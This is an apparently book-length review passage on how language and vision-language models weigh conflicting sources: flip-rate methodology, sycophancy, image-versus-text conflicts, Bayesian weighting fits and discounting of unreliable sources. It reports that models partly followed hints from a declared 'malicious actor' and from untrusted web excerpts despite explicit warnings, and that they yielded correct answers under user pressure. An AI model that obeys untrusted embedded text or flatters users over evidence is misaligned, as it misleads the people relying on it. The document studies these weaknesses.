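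Irrelevant text does sometimes change the result. When Zhang and colleagues added text that contained no evidence but matched the length of their informative additions, the effect of text order in Qwen3.5-27B fell from 41.8 percentage points to 16.0. Without this control, they would have credited the whole improvement in their other conditions to the useful information they added there.

When two claims arrive through different channels, such as a system prompt and a user message, the researcher should also test them together in one channel. If a model chooses the system prompt's "1912" over the user's "1921", it may be deferring to the system role, or it may just prefer whatever comes first or find 1912 more plausible. If it still chooses 1912 when both claims appear in one user message, in the same order, the system role can't be the whole explanation.

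Finally, some of the cues have to be correct. If every note in a test is wrong, a model that ignores all notes gets a perfect score. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, recommends asking the same question with a verified update, a plausible but false update, insufficient evidence, and an instruction to answer as if a fictional document were true. It also recommends reporting both warranted and unwarranted switches. A model that has become better at choosing between sources should make more warranted switches without making more unwarranted ones.

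### What a flip rate leaves out

Many studies report a flip rate, which is how often a model that answers correctly without a cue switches to the wrong answer a cue endorses. Counting only the answers that were correct at first excludes questions the model would have got wrong anyway, which can inflate the figure. In Ravikiran and Vohra's experiment, GPT-5.4 chose the suggested wrong option 21.4% of the time, but only 10.1% of the time on questions it had answered correctly without a cue.

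The restriction also removes every case in which changing the answer would help, so all updating looks bad. Suppose a person is right on 60% of four-option questions and equally unsure about all of them, and an independent source is right on 80%. Whenever the two disagree, the source is more likely to be right, so a person who always adopts its answer will improve from 60% to 80%. But if a researcher keeps only the questions this person got right and supplies only wrong answers from the source, the flip rate will be 100%, which is the worst possible score for the best available policy. Ravikiran and Vohra do not claim that the flips they count are irrational, and they also tested cues that name the correct answer.

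Counting flips in both directions solves the problem only if the researcher counts right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right flips separately. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) studied how models respond when a user disagrees with their answer to an arithmetic problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers far more readily than right ones, mainly because it redid the calculation. When the user was fairly confident of the opposite answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. If the two kinds of flip were combined into one rate, both models would appear to be yielding to the user.

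Some models also change their answers without any pressure. Huang and Zhang replay each conversation with the user's objection deleted and subtract the changes that still occur. For Haiku, the changes without an objection reached 26% on the longer arithmetic problems.

Even a corrected flip rate depends on both the strength of the cue and how strongly the model favoured its initial answer. De Marez and colleagues treat a flip as occurring when the shift towards the wrong answer is larger than the model's initial margin in favour of the right one. A cue that shifts the log-odds by 1 overturns an answer with a margin of 0.5 but not one with a margin of 3. Huang and Zhang found that a mildly worded opposing opinion had an effect about 40 percentage points larger on moral questions where a model's own answers were divided than on those where they all agreed. Two researchers could therefore get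 very different flip rates from the same model just by choosing easier or harder questions.

In the worked example, the threshold could hide the result completely. Suppose that without a note, the model gives 1921 the highest probability, 50%, and that a note doesn't change the relative probabilities of the three years other than 1912. Then 1912 would be the most probable year with any of the four notes. A researcher who looked only at the top answer would find no difference between good and bad sources or between quiet and loud notes.

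Shifts in log-odds avoid this problem, but De Marez and colleagues point out that the same pressure tends to produce larger shifts in more confident models. To compare models, they therefore also divide each shift by the spread of that model's initial margins.

### Expert labels, accuracy and reasoning

It is hard to tell whether a label such as "expert" sways a model through salience or reliability, because the label, like a "verified" badge, may itself be evidence. Ravikiran and Vohra attributed the same wrong option to either "a subject expert" or "most people who saw this question". The expert version overturned 41.1% of initially correct answers, compared with 12.5% for the majority version. Without knowing how often such experts are right, we can't tell whether this 29-point difference is too large. A fairer test would give both sources the same stated reliability and measure how much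 of the difference remained.

High accuracy doesn't show that a model combines sources well. Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol responded very differently to the swapped track records, but only when the evidence left the question unresolved. Both scored 100% once Zhang and colleagues added a trusted record that settled it. Most accuracy tests resemble the settled case, because each question needs a known answer.

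The preference scored from a model's probabilities may also differ from the answer the model gives after reasoning. Barua and colleagues compared the two, using only pairs in which the model had chosen the same answer under both arrangements of the letters. The answer after reasoning matched the scored preference in 75–82% of cases, depending on the model. Agreement was 82–94% where the scored preference was strongest but only 63–69% where it was weakest, and a small cue is most likely to decide the answer in those nearly balanced cases. Sampling complete answers avoids the mismatch but takes much more computation. Guo and colleagues needed hundreds of runs for every version of every question, and limited their study to models with 2–4 billion parameters.

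## Do models weigh images and text by reliability?

Vision-language models accept pictures as well as text. An image encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors, which the language model processes alongside the tokens of the prompt. With these models, researchers can closely copy the cue-conflict experiments on sight and touch.

Computer vision researchers used conflicts of this sort before these models became common. Geirhos and colleagues (2019) tested people and image classifiers on pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People mostly named the shape, while the classifiers mostly named the texture. More recent work tests conflicts between an image and a passage of text.

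### "Blind faith in text"

*Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on questions about photographs, scanned documents, mathematical figures and web pages. For most questions, GPT-4o wrote one description that led to the right answer and another that led to a wrong one. The researchers added a description to the prompt, along with a warning that it might contain errors. They then took the cases in which a model gave one answer from the image alone and a different answer from the text alone, and counted how often it gave the text-only answer when it had both.

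When the description of a photograph was wrong, LLaVA-NeXT-7B followed it 86% of the time and Claude Haiku 83%, compared with 27% for GPT-4o and 10% for Claude Sonnet. Deng and colleagues called this tendency "blind faith in text". LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy fell from 79% to 29% when the description was wrong.

The name doesn't fit all of their results. Qwen2-VL-7B followed wrong text 70% of the time on mathematical figures, 29% on photographs, and only 3% when the task was to identify a web page's brand from a screenshot and misleading page code. They also found that when models were confident about either the image or the text and unsure about the other, they tended to follow the one they were confident about.

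Later studies found other preferences. *Beyond Text-Dominance* (2026) tested ten models on text, images and audio that all contradicted one another, and found that the preferred source varied from model to model. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (Lee, Yoon and Kim, 2026) gave 13 models a passage that contradicted what they had learned in training, either as ordinary text or as a picture of the same words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 adopted the passage's answer 2.5 times as often from the picture as from the text on one set of questions, and 1.6 times as often on another. The two LLaVA models preferred ordinary text.

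The words were identical, so the difference is hard to attribute to reliability. The order of the sources also mattered when Lee and colleagues gave the models a text passage and a picture of a different passage. With the text first, Qwen3-Omni followed the picture almost nine times as often as the text. With the picture first, it followed the text about twice as often as the picture. On one of the two sets of questions, 8 of the 13 models switched preference in this way. (Deng and colleagues had found the opposite effect of order in Phi3.5, which relied more on text when the text came first.)

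How often a model follows text therefore depends on much more than a general preference for text. In *Beyond Modality Preference*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) show that it also depends strongly on image quality. The Qwen3 model they tested answered 85% of questions correctly from a clear image alone and 65% from a heavily blurred one. When they added text that contradicted the image, 47% of the model's answers matched the image when it was clear, compared with 3% when it was blurred.

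Even an ideal observer could show a fall this steep, because these shares, like a flip rate, count only final answers. When two sources are closely matched, a small loss of quality in one can reverse many answers. To tell whether a model overreacted, a researcher needs to know how strong each source was in each case.

### Which source is easier to read

In *When Modalities Conflict*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied the difficulty of the image and the text separately. In one task, the model has to name the colour of a shape. The picture might show a red square on its own, or a small, partly hidden one among other shapes. The text might say that the square is blue, or that it is the same colour as a morpho butterfly's wings.

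The researchers measured how unsure a model was about each source alone by the entropy of its answer. Entropy is zero when a single token has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. If H_text and H_image are the two entropies, the relative uncertainty is

2(H_text − H_image) / (H_text + H_image)

An entropy of 0.5 for the text and 1.5 for the image gives −1, which means the text is much easier for the model. All six models became steadily less likely to follow the text as it became harder relative to the image.

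The models differed in their *balance point*, the relative uncertainty at which a model follows the text half the time. For the Qwen models it was below zero, meaning the text had to be noticeably easier than the image for them to follow it half the time. For the LLaVA models it was close to zero or above. Raw counts can obscure this preference. Qwen2.5-VL had a stronger preference for images than Qwen2-VL, but Qwen2-VL followed images more often because it was better at reading these pictures, which made the image the easier source in more of its conflicts.

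The curve could fall whether a model blends the sources or adopts the answer it is more confident about. Another limitation is that entropy measures a model's confidence, which may be misplaced.

### A rule with two weights

Barua and colleagues tried to find out which rule the models follow. They assembled 2,765 conflicts between images and text: 1,000 about scanned documents, 1,000 about photographs and 765 about real-world scenes. In one, the model is asked what colour the sky is, given a photograph of a blue sky and a passage that describes it as overcast and gray.

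The researchers blurred each image at six levels, from no blur to a radius of 32 pixels, and replaced between 0% and 100% of the words in each passage with random ones, in steps of 20%. This gave 36 versions of each conflict. They tested four small open models: Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma3-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash.

For each version, the researchers measured the model's preference between the two answers in log-odds, with positive numbers favouring the text's answer. The rule they tested is Bayes with biased weights, in which the preference with both sources (S) is the preference with neither (π) plus the weighted shifts that each source produces alone:

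S = π + w_text e_text + w_image e_image

Each model has one pair of weights for each of the three sets of questions, and blurring the image does not change them. Blur reduces the image's influence by reducing e_image, because the model gets less information from a blurred image even when it is given only the image. In the averaging formula that Ernst and Banks tested, by contrast, the weights change with reliability.

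The table compares three rules on the combinations the researchers kept out of the fitting. R² is the share of the variation in S that a rule accounts for.

| Model | R² with two fitted weights | R² with both weights fixed at 1 | R² if the model follows the stronger source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
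| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.59 |

The rule of following the stronger source fit worst of the three for every model. The weaker source usually still affected the preference, which is good evidence of blending. Larger versions of three of the models, with up to 12 billion parameters, gave similar results, with an R² of 0.76 to 0.87 for the two-weight rule.

More complicated rules hardly helped. When Barua and colleagues added a term that let the influence of the text depend on the strength of the image, R² rose by at most 0.001. They also tried a random forest, a statistical method that can pick up many kinds of relationship, on a version of the test in which all 36 combinations were available for fitting. It raised R² by at most 0.015 over the two weights. The remaining variation, nearly a third of the total for Gemma3, therefore seems to depend on something the question-only and single-source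 measurements don't capture.

To test whether the fitted weights applied only to blur and random words, the researchers tried new kinds of damage. They blacked out part of the image and had a language model rewrite each passage to support its answer less and less. For example, a sentence in which the brand name "Rossignol" is clearly visible on a skier's skis became one in which the name is faintly visible, then one with partial lettering, and eventually one with no brand. The old weights predicted the new preferences almost as well as weights fitted to the new data, with R² differing by at most 0.021. The ratio of the two weights changed by less than 10% for all seven models on all three sets of questions.

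### Following text while favouring images

The formula shows how a model can give images more weight and still usually answer with the text. The average measurements for Qwen3.5-4B with undamaged sources are an example.

| | Scanned documents | Real-world scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Shift from the text alone | 4.36 | 4.77 |
| Shift from the image alone | −3.03 | −1.65 |
| Weight on the text | 0.54 | 0.48 |
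| Weight on the image | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Text's contribution | 2.36 | 2.27 |
| Image's contribution | −2.48 | −1.17 |
| Prior | 0.17 | −0.10 |
| Predicted log-odds of the text's answer | 0.05 | 1.00 |

In both columns, the image has about one and a half times the weight of the text. On documents, this roughly offsets the text's stronger evidence. On real-world scenes, the text is almost three times as persuasive as the image when each is shown alone, so the extra weight on the image isn't enough to offset it, and the formula predicts log-odds of 1.00, or a probability of 73%, for the text's answer.

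The text was 1.4 to 3.8 times as persuasive as the image across all four models and all three sets of questions. Barua and colleagues attribute this largely to how the conflicts are written, since the passage states its answer in words while the model has to find the conflicting answer in the picture. Two of the three sets used passages from Deng and colleagues' benchmark, so the explanation applies directly to the claim of blind faith in text.

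On this account, when models follow the text, it is mostly because the textual evidence is strong. Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash gave images more weight than text on every set of questions. Gemma3-4B followed text more often than either, though its weights were nearly equal or only modestly favoured text. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave text clearly more weight on photographs, but the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the two sources almost the same weight.

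The models still made mistakes, however. In Barua and colleagues' analysis, evidence is strong if it moves the model a long way on its own, and a plainly worded statement can do that whether or not it is true. In Deng and colleagues' test, a description that bore on the question was wrong as often as it was right. On photographs, nine of the ten models answered between 67% and 86% of questions correctly from the image alone. An observer who knew both figures would usually have sided with the image. The models had only the information that the text might contain errors, which may explain why they followed it so often but doesn't make the text reliable.

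### Estimates with a true answer

The fitted weights describe how a model combines the influences of text and image. They don't show that it combines them well, and Barua and colleagues don't claim that it does. In their experiment, neither answer counts as correct, and the formula takes e_text and e_image as given, even when the model's confidence in a source is misplaced.

The sizes of the weights are also somewhat uncertain. In the fits to individual questions, every weight was below 1, as if each source had less influence when presented with another source than when presented alone. But random error in the single-source measurements would also lower the fitted weights. When the researchers instead fitted averages over many questions, several weights rose to about 1. Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash favored images in both kinds of fit.

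Testing whether a combination is optimal requires a true answer and a measure of error. Ma and colleagues' benchmark, BayesBench, has both. Nine models estimate the position of a marker on a line, the ratio of two line lengths, the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path, and the duration of a conversation from its transcript. The first three tasks come as text, an image, or both. In the text version, a line is a row of typed characters and the path is described in words.

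BayesBench measures efficiency by dividing the error of a reference method by the model's error when given both text and image. The reference method averages the model's text-only and image-only answers using the best weights. One version calculates the weights only from the scatter of the answers. Another also uses the true values to correct each source's bias and allows for correlated errors. An efficiency above 1 means the model did better than the reference.

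GPT-5 Mini was one of the most accurate models in the study but combined its sources inefficiently. It was least efficient on the path task, where its error was 0.01 with text alone and 0.2 with the image alone, on a scale where always answering with the middle of the range gives an error of 1. If the two errors are independent and unbiased, the image should get a weight of only about 0.25%. But when GPT-5 Mini had both sources, the image still influenced its answers somewhat.

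The efficiency measure is very sensitive in a case like this. Giving the image a weight of just 5% would increase the error by nearly 40%, from 0.010 to 0.014, but the answer would still be excellent by ordinary standards. A low score shows that the model did not fully discount the poor source, but it is weak evidence of how much this hurt the answer.

Llama-4 Maverick had the opposite result, with a lower error than the reference. The reference is only the best *linear* combination of two separate answers, whereas a model that has both sources at once may be able to use one to interpret the other. Ma and colleagues suspect a non-linear strategy because a random forest predicted Llama-4 Maverick's combined answers better than any weighted average did. The result shows that the model used the two sources together well, but it doesn't show how the model combined them.

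The benchmark's other main measure, the Bayesian Consistency Score, is based on how a model changes its behaviour. Each prompt includes earlier trials, so a model can learn the usual range of answers and, as people do, pull uncertain estimates towards the middle. An ideal observer should do this more when the current evidence is worse or the background information is better. Ma and colleagues made five changes that should have this effect. They blurred the images constantly, blurred them increasingly over time, supplied a longer history, stated the range of recent values, and told the model that the data were noisy and to behave like a Bayesian observer.

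A model gains a point for each change that moves it in the right direction and loses one for each change that moves it in the wrong direction. It scores zero if it ends up almost ignoring the current trial. With five changes and three tasks, the maximum is 15. GPT-5 Mini scored highest with about 12, followed by Llama-4 Maverick with about 11, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored less than 1.

GPT-5 Mini can lead on the consistency score and do badly on efficiency because the consistency score doesn't depend on the size of a change. A tiny adjustment gets as many points as the correct one, and even no change gets a point. The blur conditions also use trials with only an image, so they show whether a model relies more on its background expectations when an image gets worse, but not whether it shifts its reliance from the image to the text. Ma and colleagues looked at that shift separately, and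 many of the models did give a blurred image less weight on the line-length task.

### How far the weights fall short

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, ran a test closer to Ernst and Banks's. Six models estimated where a marker was on a ruled line from 0 to 1. The image showed the marker as a red blob, at six levels of blur and noise. A sentence gave the position either exactly or as a range ("between a and b"), also at six levels of precision. In the conflict trials, the two sources disagreed by 0.05 or 0.10.

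The researchers measured each model's errors from the image alone and used them to calculate how much weight an ideal observer with the same errors would give the image. They then measured how steeply the model's actual weight rose with this ideal weight across the 36 combinations. An ideal observer would have a slope of 1, as with the reliability slope in the museum example.

| Model | Slope if the stated range is a strict limit | Slope if the stated range is a bell-shaped estimate |
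|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 0.11 | 0.23 |

All six models gave the image more weight when it was more reliable, but most of them adjusted far too little. How far they fell short depends on how the ideal observer interprets the sentence. If "between 0.4 and 0.6" rules out values outside that range, no model reaches the ideal. If it means "about 0.5, give or take", two models match the ideal almost exactly. Xie and Alanwar prefer the strict reading because it is the sentence's literal meaning.

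The average weights also don't show how the models arrived at their answers. Between 39% and 78% of the answers were exactly the midpoint of the stated range. A model that copies the midpoint on 70% of trials and reads the image on the other 30% has an average weight of 0.3 on the image, even though it never blends the two. Alais and Burr raised the same possibility about people, and looked for a gain in precision to rule it out. Barua and colleagues' evidence of blending doesn't have this problem, because they measured preferences within each case, not just final answers. A model's probabilities can reflect both sources even when its answer comes from only one.

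The errors occurred at both extremes. When Xie and Alanwar removed the ruler, which made positions much harder to read, five of the models gave the image an average weight of between 0 and 0.07, while the ideal weights were between 0.02 and 0.20. When the image was clean and the sentence was exact, Qwen3-VL-32B gave the image a weight of 0.70, although the sentence should have determined the answer.

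Another experiment tested conflicts between an image and what the model had learned about ordinary objects. The researchers recoloured objects in photographs, making a banana purple, for example, and asked about the colour of either "the banana" or "the object" inside a box. The models reported the colour in the picture 64% to 79% of the time. Naming the object lowered the probability of that answer by 4 to 9 percentage points. As the researchers removed more of the colour from the photograph, the name's influence grew relative to the image's in five of the six models, as it should when the image becomes less reliable. They couldn't tell whether the influence was the right size, because their Bayesian prediction was off by as much as 32 points even for objects with no typical colour.

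### Where the weights come from

Participants in Battaglia and colleagues' study may have relied too much on sight because it is usually the better guide to location. A model's preferences presumably also come from experience, namely its training.

Deng and colleagues suggest that models favour text because they were trained on much more text than images paired with text, and so make larger errors with images. Further training can change the balance. After LLaVA-NeXT-7B was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, some with correct descriptions and some with wrong or irrelevant ones, its accuracy on photographs with wrong descriptions rose from 29% to 71%. Its accuracy with correct descriptions fell from 92% to 88%, so it also made slightly less use of correct text.

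Xie and Alanwar propose that how much a model relies on a source depends mainly on what that source adds to the others during training. They tested this on models that control a simulated robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. In one group of tasks, the same scene allows ten different tasks, so only the instruction reveals which one to do. In another, the arrangement of objects already reveals the task, so the instruction is accurate but redundant.

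The researchers then gave the robot an instruction from a different task in the same scene. In the first group, a model called OpenVLA-OFT carried out the new instruction 97% of the time. In the second group, it did so at most 1% of the time and almost always performed the task that the layout suggested. The instruction had been perfectly reliable during training in both groups. Another model, π0.5, followed the instruction 28% of the time in the second group, followed the layout 30% of the time, and completed neither task in the remaining 42%.

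To test the explanation directly, Xie and Alanwar retrained a model on the first group of tasks with a coloured square in the corner of every image. The colour always identified the task correctly, so the model no longer needed the instruction. The robot still followed a conflicting instruction 92% of the time, compared with 93% when the model had trained without the square. Xie and Alanwar think that the original model could already use instructions well enough to fit the training data, which left little for the square to improve.

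## Do models discount a source they are told is unreliable?

Blur removes information from an image, so a model can rely on the image less even without separate information about its quality. But a written claim is equally legible whether or not its source is reliable. To discount a claim from an unreliable source, the model has to use information in the prompt about the source, such as a job title, a percentage or a warning.

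### A professor, a friend and a dog

Guo and colleagues tested all three kinds of description on small models that reason before they answer: Qwen 3.5-2B, Gemma 4-E2B and SmolLM3-3B. For each model, they took 800 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects, and picked one of the four options in each as the target, whether or not it was correct. They chose targets whose initial probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1. They then added a hint such as "My dog thinks the answer is (B). What do you think?" Qwen and Gemma answered every version of each question 500 times, and SmolLM3 answered each one 200 times.

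The dog's hint raised the log-odds of the target by an average of 2.40 in Qwen and 2.08 in Gemma. A friend's hint had almost the same effect, and a professor's raised them by 3.86 and 3.42. The models give a professor's hint more weight than a dog's, but they still give the dog's hint a lot. On a four-option question, a shift of 2.40 would be right for a source that is correct 79% of the time.

This may be defensible, because a user who writes "my dog thinks" is probably joking and may be passing on their own guess. That would also explain why the friend and the dog have the same effect.

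Guo and colleagues describe the effect of a hint as an *exponential tilt*. The hint multiplies only the target's probability by e^Δ, where Δ is the shift in log-odds, and all the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives the target 20% and the other three options 50%, 20% and 10%. Qwen's average shift for the dog is 2.40, so the multiplier is e^2.40, or about 11. The target's 0.20 becomes 2.2 while the other three still add up to 0.8, so its new probability is 2.2/3.0, or 73%.

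| Option | No hint | Dog names the target | Professor names the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 20% | 73% | 92% |
| Second option | 50% | 17% | 5% |
| Third option | 20% | 7% | 2% |
| Fourth option | 10% | 3% | 1% |

The second option is still two and a half times as probable as the third, whoever gives the hint. The models' actual answers fit this pattern closely. When the researchers fitted a separate shift to each question and source, the shifts accounted for 95% to 99% of the measured difference between the answers with and without a hint.

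An ideal observer's update has the same form if the source's errors are spread evenly over the wrong options. Such an observer would also shift by the same amount whatever the initial probability, and the models' average shift was nearly constant for initial probabilities between 10% and 90%. The models' responses therefore have roughly the right form, but their shifts may still be too large or too small.

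The size varied a lot from question to question, and most of that variation had little to do with the source. Guo and colleagues write the shift as

Δ = α + η

where α depends only on the source and η only on the question and the target. The shifts produced by the dog and the friend had a correlation of 0.78 to 0.89, depending on the model. Knowing how a model responded to two of the sources on a question reduced the error in predicting its response to the third by a factor of about three to four. Some variation would make sense for a professor, who knows more about some subjects than others. It is harder to see why a dog should be a better guide on the same questions.

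### Declared accuracy

In another experiment, the prompt stated the source's accuracy as a percentage, which avoids having to guess what the user meant by mentioning a dog. The source was a predictor that was correct with the stated probability and otherwise picked one of the three wrong options with equal probability. The formula for reports gives the ideal shift at each accuracy. The researchers tested nine accuracies on 200 questions per model, and the table shows seven of those accuracies.

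| Declared accuracy | Ideal shift | Qwen's average shift | Gemma's average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | 2.00 | 1.72 |
| 5% | −1.85 | 2.53 | 1.52 |
| 25% (chance) | 0 | 2.70 | 1.59 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 2.89 | 1.61 |
| 75% | 2.20 | 3.30 | 1.68 |
| 95% | 4.04 | 3.99 | 1.91 |
| 100% | +∞ | 4.41 | 2.10 |

A predictor with 0% accuracy is always wrong, so the option it picks must be incorrect. Qwen still chose that option 79% of the time, up from 49% with no hint.

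As the stated accuracy rises from 5% to 95%, the ideal shift grows by 5.89, Qwen's by 1.46 and Gemma's by 0.40. The reliability slopes are therefore 0.25 for Qwen and 0.07 for Gemma, compared with 1 for an ideal observer. The invented model in the museum example had a slope of 0.28 and moved by 1.2 for a worthless note. Qwen's slope is similar, but it moves more than twice as far as that model for a worthless prediction. At 95%, Qwen's shallow slope and its shift for worthless predictions almost cancel, so a researcher who tested only that accuracy would have concluded that Qwen was well calibrated.

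The models can move away from an option that a prompt names, as they did when a professor said the answer was *not* the target. A predictor with 0% accuracy that names the target also implies that the answer is something else, but the models didn't act on this. They may have failed to work out what 0% means, or they may have worked it out and followed the hint anyway.

These models are very small, and larger ones may do better. GPT-6 Sol, for example, completely reversed its choices when Zhang and colleagues swapped two sources' track records.

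### Bad intentions and explicit warnings

Describing the source in words had more effect than giving percentages. When the hint came from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", the target's log-odds rose by an average of only 0.44 in both models. The shift should arguably have been negative, since someone who knows the answer and wants to mislead will name a different one. The effect also varied a lot between hints, with some lowering the target's log-odds and others raising them. In its written reasoning, a model sometimes treated the malicious suggestion as an instruction.

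The malicious hint was also more misleading on questions where ordinary hints had the most influence. The researchers took the questions where the hint pointed Qwen to a wrong answer and selected the fifth on which the friend's hint had influenced it most. On those, the malicious hint raised the probability of the wrong answer by 19 percentage points, compared with 6 on a random selection.

Guo and colleagues also put the professor's and the dog's hints inside a mock web page. In some prompts, they warned the model that the excerpt was untrusted and told it not to rely on the suggested answer. The warning reduced the professor's effect from 3.67 to 1.71 in Qwen and from 3.60 to 2.06 in Gemma. It reduced the dog's effect from 2.01 to 0.99 in Qwen and from 3.18 to 1.63 in Gemma. About half of each effect remained, whereas a model that fully obeyed the warning would have shown no effect.

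### Rewards for following hints

Guo and colleagues suggest that training may have rewarded models for following hints. Developers often reward a model for some answers and penalize it for moving too far from the model they started with. If choosing the hinted answer earns a reward R and the penalty has strength β, the best policy under that objective adds R/β to the log-odds of the hinted answer, which is also an exponential tilt.

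However, that calculation compares the model before and after training on the same hinted prompt, whereas the experiments compare prompts with and without a hint in the finished model. The two comparisons are connected by an identity:

Δ = A + B − C

A is the effect of the hint on the log-odds of the target before training. B is how much training changes those log-odds when the hint is present, and C is how much it changes them when the hint is absent. Suppose the log-odds start at −1.0 without the hint and −0.6 with it, so A is 0.4. Training raises the log-odds to 1.1 with the hint (B = 1.7) and to −0.7 without it (C = 0.3). After training, the hint raises the log-odds by 1.1 − (−0.7) = 1.8, which equals A + B − C = 0.4 + 1.7 − 0.3.

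The identity is true of any training process, so it can't show that rewards were responsible. Measuring the three parts requires training checkpoints, which the researchers didn't have for Qwen, Gemma or SmolLM3, so they trained a tiny transformer (the type of network behind most language models) on 800 artificial questions with two sources of hints. One source carried no information, and the other was right about 47.5% of the time, which justifies a shift of 1.

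In the first phase, the tiny model learned to give each source the right weight. In the second, it got the same reward for following either source. After 5,000 updates, the uninformative source had a substantial positive effect, though the informative source still had a larger one. The average shift was again nearly constant over the middle range of probabilities. The second phase included no prompts without hints, but answers to such prompts also drifted because the same parameters produce both kinds of answer. In the middle range, this drift explained much of why the two sources tended to have large effects on the same questions.

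The experiment shows that rewarding a model for following hints can make it follow a source it had previously learned to ignore, which is unsurprising when following either source earns the same reward. The researchers picked the 5,000-update checkpoint for its similarity to the larger models' curves, so the resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks. They don't claim to have found the cause.

The account also explains only one of the two faults in the declared-accuracy results. If the reward is the same for every source, B is about the same for all of them, and C is exactly the same because the prompt without a hint doesn't mention a source. Training then raises every shift by a constant. This could explain why Qwen moves by 2.70 for a source at chance, but not why Qwen's shift grows by only 1.46 when the ideal shift grows by 5.89. The model must also have responded too weakly to declared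 accuracy before this training, or the rewards must have differed between sources.

### Reputations learned in training

Prompts rarely state how often a source is right, but a model may have learned something about a well-known source in training. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested whether models use such knowledge. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as a country's ratio of teachers to pupils in a given year. They then showed the models a figure attributed to one of 132 real news sites and asked for a new answer. The figure was either correct or a third, half, double or triple the true value.

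Across nearly 670,000 trials, the models updated their answers more for the more reliable site at a rate close to chance. A site's popularity affected them about twice as much as its reliability, though neither had much effect. Newer and larger models were better at accepting figures that improved their answer, but no better at distinguishing between sites. Several simple prompts helped, including one that asked the model to rate the site's reliability first.

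This test is less clean than one in which the model is told how accurate a source is, because the reliability ratings describe a site's journalism in general. A site that is careless about politics might still copy a World Bank statistic correctly, so an ideal observer could give the ratings fairly little weight. It would have little reason, though, to give more weight to popularity than to the ratings.

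### How firmly a model holds a belief

A model's first answer may also not show how much it trusts a source. Someone who has seen one head in two tosses of a coin and someone who has seen 32 in 64 both expect heads half the time. If each then sees only four heads in sixteen more tosses, the first should lower the estimate to 30% and the second only to 45%, assuming both began by considering every bias of the coin equally likely.

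*Same Answer, Different Future* separates a belief's *content* (the current prediction) from its *evidence weight* (the number of new observations it is worth). The researchers give a model some evidence about a coin, add new tosses, and measure how much the old and new evidence each affect its final estimate. If the old evidence has twice as much effect as sixteen new tosses, it is worth 32 tosses.

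An ideal observer would give a list of 64 coin tosses and a sentence stating the number of heads and tails the same weight, equal to 64 tosses. Nine open models with between 8 and 397 billion parameters gave the list a weight of between 20 and 53 tosses and the summary a weight of between 9 and 151. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. When a list and a summary led to the same estimate, adding the same new tosses to each led to different estimates in five of the six models that the researchers ran on their own computers.

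When three of the models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. The 64 tosses then carried the weight of 58 to 67 tosses in either form. The paper concludes that models don't keep a running count of the evidence behind a belief and have to recover it from the text each time. A further experiment changed the internal activations of two 8-billion-parameter models so that they made the prediction a different list would have produced. Sixteen new tosses removed most of this artificial belief, while a neutral passage of the same length left it in place. In a third model, Qwen3.8-27B, the artificial belief lasted about as well as a natural one, so the explanation may not hold for every model design.

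The same method can reveal a discount that doesn't appear in a model's first answer. In one condition, a source stated the coin's probability of heads, and its past reports had been accurate either 95% or 55% of the time. An observer who thinks the source is either right or uninformative should discount the less accurate source from the start, and should drop its figure if the tosses contradict it. Qwen3-8B at first repeated both sources' figures without a discount, but after sixteen tosses the 95% source retained 77% of its influence and the 55% source retained 30%. Qwen3-32B discounted the less accurate source immediately and abandoned it sooner, while Llama-3.1-8B did neither.

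### Learning from a record

People often judge a source by how its earlier claims turned out. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, let models do this in a game with two urns, one with mostly red chips and one with mostly blue. The model sees one chip, and another participant reports the colour of a second. The model has to work out which urn the chips are coming from and state how reliable it thinks the participant is. The report is true 80% of the time, but the model doesn't know this.

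Suppose 70% of the chips in the red urn are red and 70% of those in the blue urn are blue. If the model sees a red chip itself, the log-odds of the red urn rise by log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. A report that the chip is red is less informative because it may be false. A source that is right 80% of the time reports red with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 if the urn is red and 0.38 if it is blue, so its report adds only 0.49. If the source is right 50% of the time, its report adds nothing.

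Once they had stated a reliability, nine of the ten model configurations did the Bayes' rule calculation the prompt asked for almost perfectly, but the models had trouble choosing the reliability. Many answers put it at exactly 50%, which means ignoring the report, and hardly any put it between 50% and 60%. The models seemed to make an all-or-nothing choice about whether to assess the participant.

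The choice to discard a report depended on irrelevant descriptions of the participant who gave it. At high reasoning effort, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna discarded 46% of reports from participants described as Black and 9% from those described as white. When it assessed the reports, it gave Black participants slightly more credit, 85% compared with 81% for white participants. Arnold and colleagues call the loss of these reports *invisibilization* because an audit of only the stated judgments would miss it. The pattern varied between models, and Claude Opus 5 never discarded a report.

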